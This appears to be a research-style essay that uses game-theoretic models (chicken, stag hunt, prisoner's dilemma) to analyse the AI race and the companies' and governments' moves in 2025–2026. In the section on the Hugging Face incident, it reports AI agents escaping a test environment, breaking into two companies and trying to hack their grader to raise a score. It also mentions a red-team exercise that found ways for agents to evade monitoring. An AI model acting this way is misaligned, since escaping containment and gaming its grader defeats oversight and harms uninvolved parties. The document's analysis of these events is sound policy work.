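Competitors talk to voters, customers and lawmakers as well as to each other, and sounding worried can help them with these audiences. A company that wants to slow down without losing ground needs rules that also bind its rivals, and it will struggle to get them if it says there is nothing to fear. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) reports that Huang, who sees no risk of AI ending the world by 2030, wants development to go "as fast as we can". Stanciuc's *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026) reports that he also told a conference that no new laws were needed. These positions are consistent with each other, as are Amodei's warnings and his support for common safety standards.

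A company can also reassure the public by admitting a danger and showing what it is doing about it. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check Anthropic's safety practices, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would commit to similar oversight. If the companies keep these promises, the access will be more convincing than a statement of concern, because a company that planned to neglect safety would not want evaluators watching.

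Admitting fear can also make joint restraint easier if the game is a stag hunt. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of doom, a side that thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good will hold back if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If it thinks doom is 99 times as bad, 4% is enough. When a rival learns how frightened the other side is, it can be more confident that the other side will stop, so it has less reason to race in self-defence. In chicken, a rival that learns the same thing can probably win by pressing on.

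A leader who isn't sure which game the rival is playing therefore takes a risk by being honest. The leader can reduce that risk by offering restraint that depends on the rival's restraint and that both sides can check. Private talks might also help, since a leader could admit to being afraid without looking weak in public. But a government that publicly insists the danger is imaginary will find it harder to explain to its voters why it signed an agreement to avoid it.

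## Who yields, and what the other side gains

In both of chicken's stable outcomes, one side wins and the other yields. If the two sides are alike, the payoffs don't determine which side yields, and each has a reason to hold out for the win. Real competitors are seldom alike, and well before a crash is near, their differences may determine which one yields.

### What decides who gives way

The side with less at stake is more likely to yield. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 1, S = −1 and P = −10), a side would accept up to an 18% risk of a crash in order to win. A company with another profitable business might lose only 0.5 by yielding, and it would accept about 14%. A side that would lose more in a crash is also more likely to yield. A state that would lose 20 in a war, where its rival would lose 10, would accept only about 10%. A company with too few chips to win even if its rival slowed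 down also has little reason to run any risk.

These differences determine who yields only if both sides know about them. They can also conflict, since the side in the weaker position may have less to lose.

Custom can decide who yields, even between equals. In the hawk-dove game, suppose every animal fights for territory it already holds and retreats from territory that another animal holds. No fights occur unless an intruder breaks the rule, in which case the owner fights back. The rule works even if owners are no stronger than intruders, because both animals only need to expect the same one to yield. A visible first move can also create that shared expectation, which is why rivals may rush to commit themselves.

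AI competitors have no agreed custom for who yields, but OpenAI's charter proposes something close to one. In it, the company promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Under this rule the laggard yields, but it also judges whether the frontrunner is careful enough to deserve help. A company that sees itself as the safest developer will rarely decide that a rival qualifies.

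### Why the frontrunner may be the one to stop

The frontrunner has more reason to yield than the laggard, even though it is more likely to win. It would probably win without cutting corners, so it gains little from doing so, and a catastrophe would deprive it of a likely victory. A careful laggard will probably lose, so it gives up much less by taking risks.

People who were behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to choose the unsafe step, but this is only weak support. After rounds in which both players had chosen the safe step, the tendency was barely significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The rules also encouraged laggards to gamble. A setback could happen only to a player who won or tied, so someone who expected to lose had nothing to fear from extra risk, whereas a laggard in a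 real AI race would share in the catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh give another reason for the frontrunner to stop first. Because the danger in their model depends only on the more advanced firm, the follower adds none until it catches up. When the firms are pacing, the leader therefore waits while the follower races to catch up. The leader gives up its lead in return for a safe future. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

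### A model with four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when self-interest would lead two states to stop racing toward superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. Their model has five main quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead, and 0 means that the states are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing to a safe AI is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
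- The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters compared with capability.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner's AI stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is (1 − s)/σ.

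Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds", which differ in what the two states end up doing:

- In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.
- In *Preemption*, both race.
- In *Trust*, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion looks like one of chicken's unequal outcomes, which an example can test. The example uses a winner's advantage of 1 and sets both the uncertainty and the capability gap at 0.2. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning. It could raise that to 85% by racing alone, and the laggard could raise its own chance from 27% to 44% the same way. The payoffs below assume that a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1). All figures for this model, including the payoffs, are the author's own calculations from the paper's formulas.

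| | Frontrunner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Only the frontrunner races | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Only the laggard races | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Both race | 0.47 | 0.08 |

The frontrunner does better to pause whatever the laggard does, and it most wants both sides to pause. The laggard ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma and always does better to race, so neither side has the preferences of a driver in chicken.

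This is true throughout the model as long as catastrophe has a cost. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. From the thresholds in the paper, a state should

- pause against a rival that pauses if C > qW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1
- pause against a rival that races if C > sqW(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

A state in chicken races if its rival pauses and pauses if its rival races, so C must be below the first threshold and above the second. The second threshold is lower than the first only if s < e^(−B). But then 1 − e^(−B) is less than 1 − s, which puts the first threshold at or below qW − 1. Since q and W are at most 1, C would have to be negative, which would make catastrophe a benefit.

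This is because a second racer doesn't add enough danger. When the two states are equally capable, the risk of catastrophe at this level of uncertainty is about 10% with one racer and 15% with two. The unequal outcome comes instead from unequal capability, which gives the two states different reasons to race.

### How far the unequal outcome extends

With the other numbers unchanged, the thresholds for C are as follows.

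| | Pauses against a pausing rival if C is above | Pauses against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Laggard | 1.57 | 3.63 |

The frontrunner therefore yields alone when C is between about 0.70 and 1.57. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. A government that thought human extinction was ten times as bad as victory was good would pause even if its rival raced. The frontrunner yields alone only if the laggard's leaders fear catastrophe less than they value winning, or only slightly more.

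The size of the lead matters in a less obvious way. With C at 1:

| Capability gap | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | Both race |
| 0.2 | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |

A frontrunner with a small lead does better to race than to pause if the laggard races, and the laggard is just far enough behind to race whatever the frontrunner does. If luck matters less, with σ at 0.1 instead of 0.2, both states race even with a gap of 0.2.

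In this model, a state that "pauses" keeps working, but more slowly and with full precautions. It can still win the race, and in the example a pausing frontrunner beats a racing laggard 56% of the time. A state that actually stopped, as under the moratorium in the paper's title, would give up its chance of winning, so the model probably makes yielding look more attractive than it would be. The formulas also assume that somebody always wins, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

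They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly think losing control would be very bad. Part of their evidence is a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. But C measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning, and a poll about whether a risk exists is weak evidence of that. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

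### When the most reckless side sets the risk

Subversion seems incompatible with Polborn's finding that competitors settle on the same level of restriction, which depends on the most reckless of them.

The least restricted technology determines the danger for everybody. A player that is more careful than its rival can therefore loosen its restrictions and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger, and it will keep doing so until it matches the rival. Loosening them further does add danger. A given level of restriction lasts only if no player thinks a better chance of winning is worth the extra danger, and the first to think so is the player that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe.

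The 7% risk calculated earlier from Polborn's example applies to two players who value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. If both valued it at only a hundredth of that loss, they could reduce the risk to about 0.7%, by the author's calculation. If just one of them did, the risk would stay at about 7%. That more cautious player would much prefer the lower risk, but holding back alone would only reduce its chance of winning.

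The two models differ because they make different assumptions about whose AI is dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race ends when one side wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the frontrunner pauses, there is no danger when it wins, which in the example cuts the total risk from 15% to about 7%. In Polborn's model, every player uses its technology, so the reckless player's system is just as dangerous if that player comes second.

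Changing that assumption in the worked example removes the unequal outcome. If the laggard's hasty AI brought a 15% risk of catastrophe whoever won, the frontrunner would get about 0.33 by pausing and 0.47 by racing, so it would race too. This would hold however bad the catastrophe was, because C would reduce both payoffs equally, much as in Tan's model. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, and that this would change their results.

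Which assumption is better depends on how superintelligence arrives. If the first superintelligence can prevent all others, only the winner's precautions matter, and a strong frontrunner has a reason to be careful. If several companies release comparable systems within months of one another, as they do today, Polborn's assumption is closer to the truth.

In Polborn's model, maximum recklessness is always one equilibrium, but he notes that if the players move one after another, only the safest equilibrium survives. The first player can then show restraint and expect the others to match it, whereas in chicken the first player would race.

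### Making it easier to yield

A competitor is more likely to yield if it loses less by yielding, and in chicken the winner could reduce that loss by compensating the loser. Suppose that, with the usual payoffs, a side that races alone must pay 0.5 to the side that yielded. Racing alone is then worth 0.5 and yielding alone −0.5. At the mixed equilibrium, each side races 5% of the time instead of 10%, so the chance of a crash falls from 1% to 0.25%. With a payment of 1, winning is no better than mutual restraint, and nobody has a reason to race.

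In Roussel and colleagues' model, the frontrunner would gain by paying the laggard to pause. When C is 1, racing instead of pausing raises the laggard's payoff by 0.04 and lowers the frontrunner's by 0.23. Any payment between those amounts, conditional on the laggard pausing, would leave both better off. The frontrunner could also promise a share of the prize. If the winner of a safe race had to give the loser at least 14% of the prize's value, the laggard would pause, and both states would again be better off.

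Commercial rivals might also find such a deal worthwhile. In Gan's main example, three labs compete for a commercial prize. If one nearly stops its capability research, Gan calculates that its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1%, while each rival's rises to about 49%. The risk of catastrophe also falls, from 75% to 57%, so the two rivals could share the prize equally with the lab that held back, and all three could still expect more than if all had raced.

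Sharing the prize would also weaken the incentive to race. Gan calculates that the risk would fall from 75% to 12% if arriving early did not improve a lab's chance of winning, and to 49% if it helped half as much as in the main example. In the model, publishing every capability finding fully and immediately would work even better, because no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and their findings also reach foreign competitors.

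States might accept technology as compensation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses sharing AI resources with countries that are not at the forefront, to encourage them to join an agreement. It also describes a certification scheme whose members would restrict trade in AI products with states outside it, so that states would lose trade by refusing. Unlike money, chips or technical knowledge may help the laggard catch up. In the worked example, narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 would turn a one-sided pause into a mutual race, unless the laggard had reliably stopped.

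Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes to reward labs for cooperating without asking any of them to yield. A neutral organisation would arrange for labs to share computing power, data and discoveries and to split the gains equally. It would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on safety research. Labs would join voluntarily as long as the fee was lower than the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Kapelko recognises that these deals would also speed up the race, so the fee has to be high enough to offset the added danger. If the safety research made AI more capable, more deals could increase the danger. It is uncertain whether the organisation would reliably make AI development safer, because its funding would come from deals that speed development up.

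A state that had won overwhelming power could still refuse to share the prize. Payments avoid this problem if they are made during the pause, and only while inspectors confirm that the pause is holding.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can also take turns. One company might release its next model while the other waits, and then they would swap roles. As with a coin toss, neither would gain by breaking the pattern in any one round of chicken. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. But those turns go beyond what is safe, so the extra profit comes with a risk of disaster. Taking turns is also useless if the first turn might bring a permanent victory, because the side that waited might never get its turn.

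### A signal that tells each side what to do

A neutral third party can help even if it cannot pay or punish anyone. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Take a game of chicken with T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0:

| | B yields | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A races | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

At the mixed equilibrium, each side races a third of the time, so they crash in one contest out of nine. Each side gets an average payoff of 4.67.

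Now suppose the third party draws one of three equally likely cards. If it draws the first, it tells both sides to yield. If it draws the second, it tells A to race and B to yield, and if it draws the third, it tells B to race and A to yield. Each side learns only its own instruction.

A side told to race knows that the other was told to yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A side told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to race or yield, so it gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by racing. Both sides therefore follow their instructions without being forced. They never crash, and each gets (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average. This is called a *correlated equilibrium* because the signal links the two sides' choices. If the third party chooses the card telling both sides to yield half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the average rises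 to 5.25.

The instructions have to be private, because A would race if it knew that B had also been told to yield. The public coin toss described earlier would also prevent a crash, but with these payoffs each side would average only 4.5, because the two sides would never both yield.

The deadlier the crash, the more often the third party can tell both sides to yield. If P is −100 instead of 0, it can do so about 98% of the time, because even a small chance of meeting a racing rival is enough to deter each side from racing. The average payoff is then barely higher than at the mixed equilibrium, 5.97 against 5.96, since rivals who know how bad the crash is would already be very cautious. The signal is most valuable when they don't know. Two sides that wrongly believed P was 0 would crash 11% of the time on their own, but never if they followed the cards. The figures for the deadlier crash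 are the author's calculations.

### Who could send the signal

*Learning When to Take Advice* (2012) describes a mediator that knows what every player wants, is unaffected by the outcome, and sends each a private signal that the player may ignore. A catastrophe from AI would affect everyone, including any mediator, but the mediator only needs to have no stake in who wins. The American government might fill this role for American companies, though it could also give them orders. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would be neutral between the two countries, and it is unclear which outside government or international body both would trust.

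An independent safety auditor is a more practical candidate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a proposal in which labs hire the same auditor to test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Each lab would agree to pause certain work if the auditor told it that one of its models had failed. This signal is less arbitrary than a card because it is based on evidence that the lab's own model is dangerous. But a lab might suspect the auditor of favouring a competitor, or train its models to do well on the tests.

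The rivals might not need a mediator. *Cryptographic Implications for Artificially Mediated Games* (2010) notes that the private signals can come from another source. They could in principle use a cryptographic procedure to draw the card, so that neither side could rig the draw or see the other's instruction. They would still have to agree on how often each card should come up, and a side that thought it was winning would ask for better odds.

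A signal also works only on players who would rather yield than crash. The laggard in the worked example does better by racing no matter what the frontrunner does, so it would ignore an instruction to yield, even from a neutral sender. It would yield only if it were paid, given a share of the prize, or made more afraid of catastrophe.

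## What companies and governments did in 2025 and 2026

A competitor that expects its rival to race should hold back in chicken but race in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. If it expects the rival to hold back, it should do the same only in the stag hunt. Companies and governments had several chances to react to one another in these ways in 2025 and 2026, and their actions are better evidence than their statements of which game they were playing.

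The American government moved to speed up AI development in early 2025. In January, President Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In its action plan that July, his administration said the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

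All three games can account for this. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a government that expects China to race does best to race as well. In chicken, a loud promise to race may be an attempt to make China yield. The policy also fits Deadlock, because a government that saw little danger in AI would want to race even if China stopped.

The US government became more cautious about AI in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Trump later signed an order on government review of powerful models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*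 reports that the review period was cut from 90 days in a draft to 30 in the signed order, after pushback from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser.

Companies that wanted mutual restraint should have welcomed a rule that delayed all of them equally. Companies that objected may have preferred to race, or they may have worried about rivals the rule didn't cover, such as Chinese companies.

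### The Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and reached the internet. They had broken into at least two companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of hacking skill, and nobody had told them to attack either company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an AI swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

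Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a narrower pause, affecting parts of the company's work on its most advanced models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, about six weeks after disclosing the attack, so the pause was either short or limited.

For a few weeks the whole AI industry seemed to slow down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler added that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

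A warning shot like this should encourage restraint in chicken and in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma unless it changes the game. The August lull therefore fits chicken or the stag hunt, and the stag hunt slightly better, because in chicken OpenAI's rivals could have used its pause to get ahead.

But companies don't release models on a steady schedule, and a few weeks without a release could be chance. OpenAI's pause is even weaker evidence about the games, because a company whose agents were breaking into other firms would have had good reason to stop and fix them even without competitors.

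### The employees' statement

Also in July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. None of the signatories promised to slow down, and they wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone.

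Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma because anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. But a player who slows down alone loses in all three games, so that risk doesn't distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the other two.

In a comment on the statement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that no actor was willing to leave unilaterally. If that is right, the game isn't ordinary chicken, because in chicken someone should be willing to stop. Brinkmanship could explain why everyone was still racing in July, since each might have hoped that another would give up first, but not why they would all continue once that hope was gone.

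John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge is something everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. It can start mutual restraint in a stag hunt, but it would make no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and might encourage a company to press on in chicken. The signatories' request for ways to pace AI development across the whole frontier also makes most sense in a stag hunt, where verification can be enough to make restraint last.

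### Amodei's three steps

In early September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for pacing across the industry.

Amodei's first reason was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought every leading company should treat as if it had happened to them. His second was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but he argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

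The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

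Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. Any real slowdown depended on what others did, as with the safety policies tied to rivals' actions. Amodei also set a limit on how much democracies could slow down. Berkowitz quotes his warning that if they slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Musk replied within an hour that "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Hassabis endorsed the general direction that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he added that the company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

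Rivals in a stag hunt would probably welcome such a proposal and then carry it out, but rivals in chicken or a prisoner's dilemma might welcome it just as warmly and keep racing. The endorsements therefore couldn't show which game the companies were in. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was more informative, because outsiders could later check whether he had kept it.

### What the companies wanted

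Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in the council's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. He thinks the companies see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma".

A wish for assurance that rivals will slow down fits the stag hunt better than chicken or a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, that assurance would be a reason to speed up, and in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it would not change a company's best choice. The wish also fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which companies can notice cheating in time to respond.

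Martin's point about money gives more support to the prisoner's dilemma. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. If investors reward the company that is ahead and punish any that slows down, racing alone becomes more attractive, and a large enough reward might make a company prefer it to mutual restraint. That would turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

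Some commentators doubted that the companies were offering to give anything up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was "currently winning" the race, had just reported two profitable quarters and was about to go public. Semafor's Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. Krasodomski (2026), writing for the British think tank Chatham House in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took the warning seriously but did not want it to become a pretext for entrenching American labs.

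These suspicions are compatible with Amodei being sincere. A rule that slows everyone equally lets the frontrunner keep its lead, so a frontrunner might want one whether or not it feared catastrophe. But a frontrunner that slows down alone gives up some of its lead. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. His challenge was a fair test, even though he had opposed the longer government review.

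Critics also cited OpenAI's record on regulation as a reason for doubt. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said the company had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts.

### Promises, evaluators and new models

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

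- the company's own monitoring of its models
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. The accord creates no legal duties either, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Amodei called the accord only "a start". OpenAI launched products the same day that were designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The accord could make outside checks more common, which would help companies in a stag hunt trust one another, but it contains no request for any of them to hold back.

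Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six people and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the information could "accelerate other AI developers". Arms inspections have long raised the same problem, since what they reveal can help a rival. Embedded evaluators partly solve it because they can see the evidence themselves, but competitors then have to trust the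 evaluators' judgement.

OpenAI's record is harder to assess. In October, METR (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two outside researchers with deep access had spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. This was a serious outside check, but three weeks of testing one system is less than the lasting access Altman had promised.

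Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase was due to help from AI. Most of that year came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate indicates how much speed Anthropic had to give up, but not whether it slowed down afterwards.

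At this point the prisoner's dilemma seemed to fit best, because leaders had praised restraint and accepted some monitoring while their companies kept competing. But a stag hunt in which the companies didn't yet trust one another would have looked much the same.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the two main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was too slow.

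*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay set Anthropic back by the full six weeks, it would use up between 12% and 23% of a lead of that size over China. The setback may be smaller, since a company can keep improving its existing models while it delays the first stage of training a new one. However, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving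 a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, no company should slow down alone, so the delay counts against the simplest version of that game. Chicken allows for such a delay, because one side yields while the others race. The delay also fits the models in which the frontrunner has more reason to be careful than the laggards. In a stag hunt, a company might slow down first if it expected others to follow.

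Another explanation for the delay involves none of these games. Stolen weights would let a rival catch up without doing the work, so better security protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public. Customers may also pay more for a better-aligned model. If these benefits were large enough, the delay would have been worthwhile whatever Anthropic's competitors did.

Rivals' response to Anthropic's six-week delay would help show whether they are playing chicken or a stag hunt. In chicken they should use the delay to catch up, and in a stag hunt they should slow down too. By early December it was too soon to tell. OpenAI's November release came during the delay, but OpenAI wasn't exploiting the delay if it didn't yet know about it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI as also wanting to pace AI development, which OpenAI had already said in September.

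Amodei and Mowshowitz both expect rivals to copy Anthropic, but they disagree about what the rivals will copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top" on safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says other companies then nearly always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz replies that by racing to superintelligence, Anthropic also induces others to race. Neither view fits chicken, in which rivals should do the opposite of what Anthropic does.

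### How investors reacted

Investors' reactions were less consistent than Martin's argument implies. AI stocks fell after the September essay, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it disclosed its delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have moved the price, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, though it does suggest that a short delay need not ruin a company.

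Anthropic had already gone public on November 19 and raised $81 billion when it disclosed the delay 11 days later, so the disclosure could not disrupt the offering. A leaked version of its prospectus had warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors had at least some notice that the company might put safety first.

OpenAI delayed its stock market listing, and Altman said that the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay does not in itself slow AI development. Staying private may spare OpenAI some short-term pressure, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would also want a return.

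### Talks between the United States and China

The American government's reasoning about China fits chicken poorly. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September, "because the Chinese won't pause." An opponent's refusal to stop is the best reason to yield in chicken, but it is a good reason to race in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt where trust has failed. Bessent added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Taken literally, this means that losing to China would be as bad as any catastrophe.

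Later that month, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States. Amodei's second essay cites a White House fact sheet on steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States has put these commitments in writing, but a fact sheet is one government's account of a meeting, not a treaty.

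Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

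If the crash is a war, these steps make sense for rivals in chicken. A hotline makes it less likely that a misunderstanding will start a war that neither side wants. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions would rule out fully automated threats. But countries would want to avoid an accidental war in any of the three games, so the talks are only weak evidence that the rivals are playing chicken.

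Neither government is reported to have offered to slow the development of more powerful AI. In his September essay, Amodei had judged that a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement, joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. The reported promise about military decisions resembles the easiest kind, and a hotline would require even less. On development, both countries therefore behaved as they would in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt without trust.

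Anthropic seems to treat Chinese competitors differently from American ones. It slowed down without waiting for its American rivals to do the same, but Amodei still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. If he means this, then above some level of danger Anthropic would prefer to stop whatever its rivals did, and none of the three games would describe its choice.

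Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to go much further. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

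A pause like this would be a much better test than anything either government has tried. If China used it to get ahead, that would fit both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. If China also paused, without being paid or threatened, that would be strong evidence for a stag hunt.
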